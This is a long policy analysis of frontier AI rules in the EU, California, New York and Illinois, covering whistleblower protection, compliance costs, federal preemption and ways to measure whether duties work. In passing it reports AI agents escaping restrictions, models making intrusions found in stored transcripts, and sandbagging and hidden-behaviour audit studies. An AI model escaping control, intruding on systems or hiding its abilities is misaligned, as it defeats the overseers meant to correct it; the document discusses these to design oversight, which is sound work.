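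Most frontier developers do most of their work in the United States, which limits the EU rules in practice. The directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so it probably offers little to an engineer fired in San Francisco. The Code partly fills this gap by including non-retaliation against anyone who reports systemic risks to the authorities. But it lists this only as an example of a healthy risk culture, which is much weaker than a right an employee can enforce in court.

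### Did late amendments hollow out the Californian protection?

*How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) explains that the protections in SB 53 followed complaints from employees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In 2024, journalists published terms from OpenAI's exit agreements that could cost departing employees their vested shares if they criticized the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms.

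Critics think the final law protects too few people. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. Earlier versions of the bill had also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. According to the California Legislature, the Assembly made its major amendments on September 5, 2025, near the end of the session. A California Assembly committee warned in its analysis that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, because the latest changes were printed only the week before.

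Supporters can reply that other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 expressly preserves their right to report violations of its rules. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) also credits the law with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell covered employees about their rights.

The general law still leaves an important gap, because it protects reports of illegal conduct but not of dangerous conduct that is legal. Suppose an engineer who maintained servers, and whose job did not involve handling risk, had seen OpenAI's agents escape their restrictions in May and told the attorney general. She would have been protected only if she had reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI was breaking a law. California officials later concluded that SB 53 did not require even the break-in to be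 reported. A safety researcher with the same information could have been protected even if no law was being broken, but he would have had to connect the danger to a catastrophic risk.

So Winshell's word "illusion" is too strong for safety staff, who have real remedies, but it fairly describes the position of many other engineers. Extending the protection to everyone who works on a model, including contractors, would place almost no burden on developers unless they retaliated.

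There is no official count yet of the reports employees made through California's channel in 2026. The attorney general must publish an anonymized summary every year, starting January 1, 2027, and the reports themselves are exempt from public records requests. The year's main incidents came to light through a victim's own monitoring, a company's search of its transcripts and outside researchers' work. That doesn't show the channel failed, since a report that led a company to fix a problem quietly would not appear in the public record.

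### Evidence from finance

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who had exposed them. Employees accounted for 17% of detections, the media and industry regulators for 13% each, auditors for 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission for 7%. Among the employees whose names became public, 82% said that as a result they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

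Financial rewards seem to have made a large difference. In health care, where employees who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. The study also covers only detected frauds, and the same researchers later estimated that about two-thirds go undetected.

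SB 53 protects whistleblowers but doesn't pay them. Giving them a share of the money recovered, as in health care cases, wouldn't change much at SB 53's current penalties. The maximum fine is $1 million, so a 30% share would be $300,000, which may be small compared with the company stock a senior AI researcher would put at risk. Larger rewards would require higher penalties or a separate fund. Rewards could also tempt employees to wait for a violation to get worse, so any such scheme should reward early reports.

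Internal reporting channels also look useful. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) analyzed more than a million reports that employees of US public companies had made through internal hotlines. Companies whose reporting was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. Frequent hotline use may therefore be a good sign, and a complete lack of reports should concern a developer's board. But companies where employees feel free to speak may also be better run in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

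The same problem affects research on chief risk officers, because cautious firms tend to appoint strong ones. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) built an index of how powerful the risk function was at large US bank holding companies, based partly on whether the chief risk officer was among the best-paid executives and how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. Ellul and Yerramilli also followed banks over time, which removes the effect of any lasting difference in caution but can't rule out that a bank became more cautious and strengthened its risk officer for the same reason.

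Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin (2017) studied 157 banks and found that after banks appointed chief risk officers, they held more of the complex new derivatives that later caused large losses. One of their explanations is that trading managers watched their own risks less closely once somebody else had the job. The two studies can both be right, because this one mainly measured whether a bank had a risk officer, while the other measured the officer's power. An AI company that creates a safety team to satisfy the Accord but gives it no authority could make its product teams feel less responsible for risk than before.

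Research on internal control rules supports the assurance role. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, US public companies have had to assess their own financial controls, and larger ones also need an auditor to check the assessment. Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay (2017) estimated the effects of exempting smaller companies from the audit. Between 2007 and 2014, these companies saved $388 million in fees. But some of them wrongly reported that their controls worked and left the weaknesses unfixed, which cost them an estimated $719 million in earnings. The second figure depends on assumptions about how the companies would have performed with better controls, but it suggests that a company's statement about its own controls is considerably more reliable when someone independent checks it.

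## How could compliance be simplified without losing protection?

Smaller US companies that avoided the Sarbanes-Oxley audit seem to have lost more than they saved in fees. Simplifying frontier AI rules carries the same risk, because a duty that looks like paperwork may support something important. The safest way to simplify is to remove duplication. The EU, California and New York ask developers for many of the same facts in separate documents, and regulators could merge those documents without losing any information.

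### What compliance costs

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what the final Code or SB 53 costs a frontier developer. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers the state's costs, such as enforcing the whistleblower rules. The other available estimates are for earlier drafts or AI rules in general.

The most detailed cost estimate comes from The Future Society, a nonprofit that favored strict rules. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) covered Article 28b, the European Parliament's proposed text on general-purpose models. It assumed that a developer would add five full-time staff for internal evaluations, two of them researchers, at San Francisco salaries. They would work for three months on a model trained with 10^24 operations and for 5.33 months on one trained with 10^26. For the larger model, outside evaluation would add about €410,000, and documentation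 and quality management would add a flat €360,000. The total for that model is about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of the roughly €2 billion needed to build it.

These assumptions are rough. The estimate leaves out the cost of better security, and it predates duties such as the Code's six-monthly updates. But even if the true cost were ten times as high, it would still be less than 1% of the investment.

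An opponent of New York's RAISE bill also estimated a modest compliance cost. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked leading language models to estimate the hours needed to comply with the June 2025 version of the bill. They estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At an assumed $250 an hour, the highest first-year estimate comes to about $700,000. The real cost may be lower because that version required outside audits and the final law does not. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, which tried the same method on other rules, calls compliance cost estimates "notoriously unreliable", and those produced by language models may be no better.

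*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats much larger estimates, which put the cost of complying with the AI Act at up to €400,000 for some systems and models, or as much as 17% on top of development costs. The 17% figure can't sensibly apply to a frontier model. For a model that cost €2 billion to develop, it would come to €340 million, enough to pay 1,700 people €200,000 each for a year.

Delaying a model's release can cost more than compliance staff. A model that brings in $1 billion a year earns about $2.7 million a day, so a one-day delay would cost more than The Future Society's whole estimate, although some of that revenue would be postponed, not lost. Reports don't delay a release if staff write them while tests are still running.

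For safety, the main drawback of compliance work is that it takes time from people who could be looking for flaws. Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53 Expanded Compliance Guide for Frontier AI Developers* advises companies to form a working group of lawyers, AI researchers and security staff. If three safety researchers each spent two weeks rewriting the same results for different regulators, that would take six weeks of work, as much as it took METR and Redwood Research to find several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. No public data show how much time developers lose this way, but regulators could ask them.

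### One release in the EU, California and New York

A US developer that has more than $500 million in revenue and has signed the Code would have to produce at least ten documents, not counting the EU's copyright paperwork, if it released a new model in the EU, California and New York in March 2027. This assumes the model was trained with 3 × 10^26 operations.

| Document | Deadline | Recipient | Main facts requested | Overlap |
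|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notice of a frontier-tier model | Two weeks after the developer knows the model will pass the threshold | European Commission | Computing power | Slight |
| EU safety framework | Before release | AI Office | How the developer manages risk | Large |
| California framework | Already public; changes within 30 days | Public | How the developer manages risk | Large |
| New York framework | Already public; yearly review | Public | How the developer manages risk | Large |
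| EU Model Report | By release, then usually every six months | AI Office | This model's risks, tests and safeguards | Large |
| California transparency report | By release | Public | This model's risks and tests | Large |
| New York transparency report | By release | Public | This model's risks and tests | Large |
| EU Model Documentation Form | Ready by release; supplied on request | AI Office and companies building on the model | Technical details and intended uses | Some |
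| California internal-use summary | Normally every three months | Office of Emergency Services | Risks from use inside the company | Some |
| New York disclosure statement | On file before the developer operates there | State office | Details of the company | Slight |

New York may also require internal-use summaries, since METR (2026) lists the state's duties as the same as California's except for a more detailed framework and faster incident reports. Illinois will require its own disclosure statement from January 2027, with a penalty of $1,000 a day for operating without one, and its framework duty will start a year later.

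Six of the ten documents cover only two sets of facts. California's and New York's requirements overlap almost completely. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York now uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, and Davis Polk quotes a New York framework clause that repeats California's word for word. A developer can probably publish one framework and one transparency report for both states, as long as it includes the extra detail New York requires.

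Adding the EU is harder because the Code also covers harmful manipulation, and the Model Report must justify the release and include random samples from the tests. The developer could put these in a confidential annex to an otherwise public report. Merging the three frameworks into one and the three release reports into another would cut the ten documents to six.

Incident reports could be merged too. If the new model escaped human control and someone died, the developer would have 72 hours to tell New York, 10 days to tell the AI Office and 15 days to tell California. One notice within 72 hours would meet all three deadlines, except that the EU allows only two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code then requires progress reports at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Sending those to the states as well would take almost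 no extra work and would give state officials the root cause analysis that California's form leaves out.

### Which industry objections hold up?

*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, described many of the Code's draft safety commitments as too prescriptive or duplicative. The draft called for developers to commit a set percentage of engineering hours, which the paper argued would lock in current methods of risk assessment. The paper also opposed six-monthly reports on whether developers were following their frameworks and whether the frameworks were adequate. It argued that these reports would take safety engineers and researchers away from their work, and proposed updates only after a major shift in a model's risks.

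The final Code met some of these objections. It sets no minimum staffing level and lets signatories set their own security goal above a basic minimum. But it still requires signatories to update the Model Reports on their most capable models every six months. Freshfields still describes the EU's approach as "highly prescriptive" and "compliance-heavy" compared with California's.

A fixed timetable can produce redundant reports, as the paper rightly says, but a company that decides for itself whether its model's risks have changed has a reason to decide that they haven't. At Anthropic, according to Karnofsky, people hesitated to loosen the filters partly because they would have to explain the change in the next update. A much shorter update could preserve that effect. Every six months, the developer would list each change to its safeguards and sign a statement that nothing else had raised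 the risk. It would write a full report only if something else had.

Rinehart raises a different kind of duplication when he asks why a model that passes an independent audit should also have to meet a separate standard of reasonable safety. The answer depends on what the audit checks. An audit of procedures, like the one in Illinois, can't replace a rule about which models a company may release.

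### Relief that already exists

The Code is right to exempt "similarly safe or safer" models from outside evaluation. Roughly, a new model qualifies if it scores no higher on quick benchmarks than one the signatory has already assessed, and the signatory knows of no change that would foreseeably raise the risk. The comparison should always be with a model that had a full assessment. If developers could compare each model with the last exempt one and ignore gains of 2%, ten updates could add up to a 22% gain without any outside evaluation.

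California can allow developers to meet SB 53's incident-reporting requirements by following a federal standard instead. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that tells the office it will follow the designated standard then counts as complying with California's, but if it violates the federal standard, it also violates state law. The federal standard doesn't have to require reports to California, so the state might not learn of incidents unless federal officials share them.

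There is currently no obvious federal rule to designate, since the White House Accord does not include incident reporting. Writing such a rule could take years. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that in 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later "reportable incident" still had no settled definition.

Smaller developers get relief based on revenue. New York first planned to define a large developer by its spending on computing power, with thresholds of $5 million for one model and $100 million in total, but switched to California's $500 million revenue test. Revenue is easy to check but a poor measure of how dangerous a developer's models are. A start-up with rich investors and no customers could train one of the most capable models in the world and owe only the lighter duties. Compliance costs are also a weak reason to exempt it. The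 Future Society estimates that documentation and quality management cost 0.59% of the investment in a model trained with 10^24 operations, which is a far larger share than for the biggest models but still small.

OpenAI has tried writing one framework for several regulators. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* serves both as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework it owes under the Code. This saves work, but the document covers only what the company calls "baseline legal requirements". In announcing it in May, OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond current law. OpenAI therefore still maintains two overlapping documents, and as at Anthropic, the more ambitious promises are in the one it did not write for regulators.

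The EU's largest recent simplification hardly concerned frontier models. In June 2026 the Parliament gave final approval to changes to the AI Act under the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU technology law, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), the changes postponed some duties for AI systems, removed overlapping rules for machinery, and banned tools that make fake nude images. The Act regulates AI systems, the products companies build with models, separately from the models themselves. The Omnibus does not appear to have changed the Article 55 duties. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule that August.

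### How to remove a duty safely

Merging documents keeps all the information, while abolishing a duty may not. A regulator could test a proposed cut in five steps:

1. Name the decision that depends on the duty.
2. Find out what else covers the same risk.
3. Suspend the duty for a trial period, if possible for only some developers at first.
4. Watch an indicator chosen in advance.
5. Restore the duty if the indicator passes a stated level.

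If nobody can name a decision at the first step, the duty is probably paperwork. The regulator should ask both the company that writes the document and the people who might use it, because the company may not know how journalists or investigators use its reports.

The indicator is the hardest part to get right. Catastrophes are too rare to serve, so the regulator needs something that happens often enough to show a change during the trial. If an event normally happens λ times a year, independently and at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none in a trial of t years is

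**P(none) = e^(−λt)**

An event that normally happens once a month has almost no chance of not happening for a whole year, but one that normally happens once every five years has an 82% chance, so a year-long trial without one would provide very little evidence.

| Step | Merge the release reports | Abolish record keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether officials or outsiders challenge a release | Who was responsible for an accident, and what to fix |
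| Other cover | The shared report and its annex | None for records that exist nowhere else |
| Trial | One year | Would destroy evidence |
| Indicator | Requests for facts that a separate report would have contained | Investigations that fail for lack of records |
| Restore if | Officials need such facts for more than one release in five | Too late for the missing records |
| Result | Merge | Keep, but remove duplicates |

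The merged release report is a good candidate because mistakes would show up quickly and do little harm. If the report left out something the AI Office needed, the office could ask for it and add a line to the template. The limit of one release in five is arbitrary, but setting it in advance stops either side from reinterpreting the result.

Abolishing record keeping could reduce protection, though it looks like a better candidate for abolition because most records will never affect a decision. Rinehart asks why a law should require five years of records if a company's safety protocols work, but without the records nobody can tell later whether they worked. Anthropic found its models' four intrusions by searching stored transcripts, and one of them was about seven months old by then. Anthropic may have kept those transcripts for its own reasons, but a company that deleted such material after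 a few months would have had nothing to search.

The retention rules could still be simpler. The Code requires developers to keep model records for ten years and incident records for five. California requires them to keep redacted text for five years, and Illinois requires them to keep the full audit report while the model is in use and for five years afterward. A developer could keep everything in one archive for the longest period that applies to any of it, which would usually cost less than having lawyers sort the files.

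California would need new legislation to run such a trial, because its agencies can't suspend a statutory duty on their own. ARI complains that SB 53 is hard to update, since an agency can only recommend changes to key definitions and the legislature must then act. ARI wants agencies to be able to set stronger standards. The same law could also let them drop a duty that had failed its test.

### Would one federal standard be simpler?

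A single federal law could replace several state filings with one. Developers have asked for such a law, and not all of them want a weak one. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI called in September for testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that could delay a release.

A federal law would simplify compliance less than the phrase "patchwork of state laws" suggests. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that New York's law avoids adding to a patchwork because it harmonizes directly with California's. CSIS found that most frontier rules impose the same main kinds of duty and differ more in what they govern. The main issues are therefore how strong a federal law would be and whether states could go further.

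A draft bill from Anthropic showed how much depends on those details. Politico published it on October 16, 2026, after the company shared it confidentially in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

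Safety advocates reacted angrily to Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that it is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. He also fears that passing a weak law would use up the political opportunity for a stronger one.

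Critics have a good argument against the word "imminent", because it requires evidence of danger and the most worrying cases so far have involved a lack of evidence of safety. OpenAI delayed Astra because it could not rule out a critical ability, and METR thought Anthropic's report was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. Under the draft, a government with only such doubts would apparently have to allow a release.

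There is also a reasonable case for requiring strong evidence before the government blocks a model. The government took Fable 5 offline without any published standard, over a weakness that Anthropic considered minor. A rule that made officials prove their case in court would prevent that, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in such a rule. A better compromise might let the government delay a release briefly on weaker evidence and require the stricter proof only for a longer ban.

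Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said policymakers had wanted to see the company's published proposals written as a bill. He said Anthropic had shared the draft with only a few offices and that it did not contain everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that companies circulate drafts that fall short of their ideal law, but argues that this one set a bad starting point for negotiation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

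A federal law modeled on California's equivalence clause would avoid much of this dispute. States would accept compliance with a federal rule in place of their own if the federal rule was at least as strict, and otherwise keep their own. Developers would still face some differences between states, but Congress could not remove Illinois's audit requirement by passing a law without one.

A strict federal rule would also need an agency able to apply it. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal that would make developers submit models to CAISI, the federal testing center, before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a model, and developers could release it once a deadline passed, even if the tests were unfinished. A state that gave up its own testing rule in exchange for this one might get very little protection if CAISI was short of staff.

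### California's case for more duties

California Governor Newsom's report of November 18, 2026 starts from the view that the existing duties are too weak. Its main recommendations would have the state set baseline safety standards instead of the companies. Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and use. Developers would report more incidents and have verified plans for containing and shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, which the report describes as a model designing its own successor without human input.

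Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office. Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling".

The proposals on incidents and containment have the best evidence, because the Hugging Face break-in exposed gaps in both. Singer, Bateman and colleagues also concluded in their Carnegie Endowment report that California must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. State-set standards would fix the central weakness of SB 53, which enforces whatever a developer chooses to promise. But the governor's office says the standards would apply to all AI companies. Taken literally, that would include thousands of firms with no model near the frontier, which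 could face a large compliance burden with almost no reduction in catastrophic risk.

A state can add duties without adding paperwork. For example, if it required developers to isolate dangerous tests from the internet, their frameworks would no longer need several pages describing their approach to isolation. A developer could state that it meets the standard and explain any exceptions. The legislature would have to repeal the requirement to describe the approach when it added the new standard, or developers would have to do both.

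The cap on self-improvement would be the hardest proposal to put into law. METR's October assessment suggests that AI was already greatly speeding up Anthropic's research while people still directed the work, so a cap that applied only once a model needed no human input would take effect late. An earlier trigger would need a reliable measure of the speedup, and METR's estimate was very rough.

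## What evidence would settle the disputed cases?

Many arguments over frontier AI obligations depend on facts that nobody has measured yet. Researchers could measure many of them within a year or two, though not by counting catastrophes.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose developers release 30 frontier models under some rule and none causes a catastrophe. If every release has the same independent chance *p* of causing one, the chance of 30 clean releases is (1 − p)^30. The highest *p* that fits this record at 95% confidence is the value at which 30 clean releases would happen only 5% of the time:

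**(1 − p)^30 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095**

The record therefore rules out only rates above about 10% per release. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean releases, so lowering it to 1% would take about 300 clean releases, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000.

A good rule would also be hard to tell from a useless one. If a rule cut the incident rate from 1% to 0.1% per release, the chance of 30 releases without an incident would be 97% with the rule and 74% without it. After seeing 30 such releases, someone who had thought the rule was 50% likely to work should raise that estimate only to 57%.

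*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns against trusting a good record, using the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. By the formula above, nine successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 28%, and the whole shuttle fleet's 24 successes with a rate of up to about 12%. The formula also understates the possible failure rate for AI, because it assumes that the risk stays constant even as models become more capable.

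### Should evidence come before rules?

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he wanted AI rules to be based on "empirical evidence and science." The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that policymakers should pursue "highly committal" policy only if the risks first meet a high evidentiary standard.

Casper and colleagues reply that this standard can make the evidence harder to get. Developers hold most of it and have little reason to share it, and lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers because a court might later see the record. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies also called for more research to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues therefore separate substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a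 reason to adopt process rules immediately. They list 15, including outside risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

They are right about who holds the evidence, but they understate the drawbacks of process rules. They call the risk of some companies doing unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible," yet the Nimrod's safety case shows that a document can make people stop looking for hazards. A process rule also has to produce the right kind of evidence. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) points out that under SB 53, companies are expected to describe what they do, not to prove that it works.

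The two camps are closer than they sound, since Bommasani's group also called for model registration, testing and incident reporting. They differ mainly over burdensome rules such as a forced pause. A legislature need not wait for deaths before adopting even those rules, since *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also counts simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as evidence. A reasonable compromise is to adopt light duties now, study the effects of each, and require more evidence before imposing burdensome ones, unless the harm in question would be irreversible.

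### Six designs that could work

| Design | Data needed | Main weakness | Who could run it | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision log | The planned decision, the finding and the final decision | Staff may credit a favorite duty | Regulators, or assessors working inside a company | Developers |
| Planted flaws | Known flaws mixed with clean cases | Real flaws may be harder to find | AISI, universities, developers | Whoever plants the flaws |
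| Randomly assigned auditors | Dozens of audits, with rechecks | Few developers and few auditors | Illinois or the AI Office | Auditors and developers |
| Two blind teams | Each team's separate list of flaws | Both may miss the same ones | AISI and CAISI | The two teams |
| Staggered start dates | The same outcome before and after, in both groups | Developers sell one model everywhere | Universities | Developers and state agencies |
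| Recorded forecasts | Dated probabilities and questions that resolve soon | Nobody sees what the other choice would have led to | Forecasting groups | The public |

A decision log would help estimate *c*, the chance that a company would have made the same fix anyway, which is the hardest number to estimate in the earlier formula. Before seeing an audit's findings, the developer writes down what it plans to do and gives the regulator a sealed copy. Afterward it records what it did. If audits covered 60 decisions and changed none, the formula for clean releases would put the true share of changed decisions below about 5%. This is far more useful than 30 clean releases because companies make decisions every week. But the log must also record the stakes of each decision, since one changed decision in 50 could justify the duty if it kept a dangerous model from release.

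Testers can measure *d*, the chance of detection, by planting flaws in a model's safeguards. If they hide 20 flaws and a review process finds 12, its estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. A test of this size can identify a very poor process but can't distinguish a mediocre one from a good one. Finding 120 of 200 would narrow the interval to about 53% to 67%. To show reliably that a process with an 80% detection rate is better than one with a 60% rate, testers would need about 80 flaws for each.

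The test also needs cases without flaws, because a process that flags everything will find all 20 flaws. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise by AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic in which one team trained some models to hide their abilities and another tried to identify those models. The second team could not do so reliably, and harmless quirks in the other models led to false alarms. Taylor and colleagues caution that ten models and one team of investigators are too few to estimate a detection rate. They also found that training on a single correct example restored the hidden abilities in every underperforming model, so testers may be able to remove this problem without being able to detect it.

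*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger project, tested an AI investigator on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a secret political loyalty. With ten guesses per attempt, the investigator identified the behavior 35.5% of the time using ordinary chat and 58% using the best extra tool. With that tool, it succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behavior from documents describing it, but the tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. A detection rate therefore applies only to flaws like the ones planted. The investigator ran 16 times on each model, or nearly 900 times per tool, but because there were only 14 behaviors, the results are much less certain than those from 900 independent trials would be.

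Regulators could use planted flaws to test a company's people as well as its models. A developer could stage a fake agent escape at night and see whether the alert reaches someone who can stop the run. Twenty such drills a year would cost little, and a few in early 2026 might have revealed why the warnings at OpenAI led to no action.

With two blind teams, researchers can estimate how many flaws nobody has found. Suppose team A finds 12 flaws, team B finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. Team B found half of A's flaws, so its 10 are probably about half of the total:

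**total ≈ (12 × 10) / 6 = 20**

The teams have found 16 different flaws between them, which leaves about four undiscovered. If both teams use the same tools, they will tend to miss the same flaws and the estimate will be too low. AISI and CAISI already attack some of the same safeguards, so they could test them separately and then compare lists of flaws. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar check for whole audits. A second auditor would repeat the work with the same access, and a watchdog would track how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

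Random assignment worked for pollution auditors in Gujarat, but frontier AI has far fewer companies. Suppose auditors chosen by the company report a serious problem in 20% of audits, and randomly assigned ones do so in 50%. Researchers would need about 39 audits of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If the Illinois law covered eight developers, its yearly audits would take almost ten years to reach that total of 78. It would be faster to break each audit into separate claims and randomly choose which ones a second, independent auditor rechecks. Who pays could also be assigned at random. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds so little evidence on payment models that it recommends research instead of choosing one.

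The three state laws are too similar for researchers to learn much from their staggered start dates, even though CSIS describes the states as laboratories. The Illinois audits allow a cleaner before-and-after comparison, but they will start for all large developers at once, leaving no unaudited large developers to compare against.

Comparing signatories of the Code with other companies may not isolate the Code's effect, because companies whose practices already fit it may be more likely to sign. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies and found that the first group to sign generally did better than later ones, which it attributes to the first group's practices already fitting the commitments better. It is also hard to isolate a law's effect by comparing models on either side of its threshold. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment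 noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's compute threshold, though CAISI had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies differ in many ways besides whether the law covers their models.

Before-and-after comparisons also produce false successes. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested for changes around 22 governance events and found few statistically significant ones. It doesn't treat those few as proof of causation. With 22 tests at the usual 5% level, about one should look significant by chance even if none of the events had any effect.

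Forecasts recorded in advance keep people from reinterpreting a result after they see it. For example, 77 forecasters greatly overestimated how well novices would do with language models, so nobody could later say that the result was obvious. Forecasters could make similar predictions about safety duties, such as how many serious problems the first Illinois audits will report. They could also predict the effects of a rule that a state is still considering, but if the state rejects the rule, nobody will learn whether they were right.

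Two less demanding methods cannot replace these studies. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) uses language models to extend ordinary people's ratings of scenarios and policies to many more cases. This may help a regulator choose what to test first, but it produces only predictions. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores policies on 25 criteria and warns that a high effectiveness score is not evidence that a policy caused an outcome.

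### Five disputes and the results that should decide them

Karnofsky thinks the threat of a pause put pressure on how people at Anthropic judged risk, while his critics think a public roadmap without a pause has no force. To test his claim, researchers could give staff at several developers the same ambiguous test results and ask whether the model had crossed a threshold. Half, chosen at random, would be told that a yes leads to a long pause, and the rest that it leads to a public report. If 40% of the first group and 60% of the second would say yes, a study with about 200 participants would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A difference that large should weaken the case for pauses, while a precise estimate near zero should weaken Karnofsky's claim.

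This would still test only judgments on paper. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that a successful trial supports a claim only about the intervention, outcome and setting it covered. Small trials are also a risk, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that decisions about deployment thresholds can't rest on underpowered or poorly documented studies. The critics' claim is easier to check because Anthropic's Roadmap is public. If the company misses most of its goals without consequences, or reports a high risk and releases the model without new safeguards, the critics are right. If it meets demanding goals on time, they should give roadmaps more credit.

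Whether model reports should be public or confidential depends on what readers of each version can find. The AI Office could plant reasoning errors in a sample report and randomly assign reviewers the public or full version. If readers of the full version catch many more errors, regulators need that version, but if both groups catch about the same number, confidential filing adds little. AISI could test the argument for secrecy by giving the public report to half of its attack teams and comparing how long each team takes to break the model's filters. If the teams with the report are much faster, supporters of publication should reconsider.

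Finding errors is not enough, so the AI Office should also publish how many Model Reports it has received, how many it has questioned and how many safeguards changed as a result. If the last number is still zero after two years, confidential reports will look like paperwork.

The most useful way to test mandatory outside audits is to have the developer give the regulator, before each audit, a sealed list of every serious weakness it already knows about. Only problems missing from the list count as the audit's discoveries. If randomly assigned auditors with full access keep finding nothing new at a company, supporters should accept fewer audits there. If the auditors find serious new problems and the company fixes them, opponents should accept that the audits work. Researchers should report results for each developer separately, since an average could hide a careless company among several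 careful ones. A developer might pad its list with vague entries, so each entry needs enough detail for someone else to reproduce the weakness.

Developers could test a duty to report near misses on data they already have. Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts confirmed four intrusions. METR or a state agency could apply a proposed reporting trigger, such as unauthorized access to an outside system, to the same transcripts. The trigger would be practical if it caught all four intrusions and produced 50 reports, but 50,000 would prove right the critics who expect trivial reports. A trigger that catches all four could still have a true detection rate as low as 47%, so OpenAI and AISI should add their own cases.

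Critics also fear that a reporting duty would make companies monitor less. A fall in reports after the law starts could mean that models behave better, that companies use them less or that staff have stopped looking for problems. Abraham and colleagues argue that incident counts can't measure risk without knowing how much people use a system and how often they report problems. Self-driving cars are a rare case with data on both incidents and use, because California requires companies to report collisions and records the miles their cars drive. The equivalent for AI agents would be alerts per million runs, checked against how many staged escapes monitors catch. The critics would be right if alerts fell and monitors also missed more of the staged escapes, and wrong if monitors caught as many as before.

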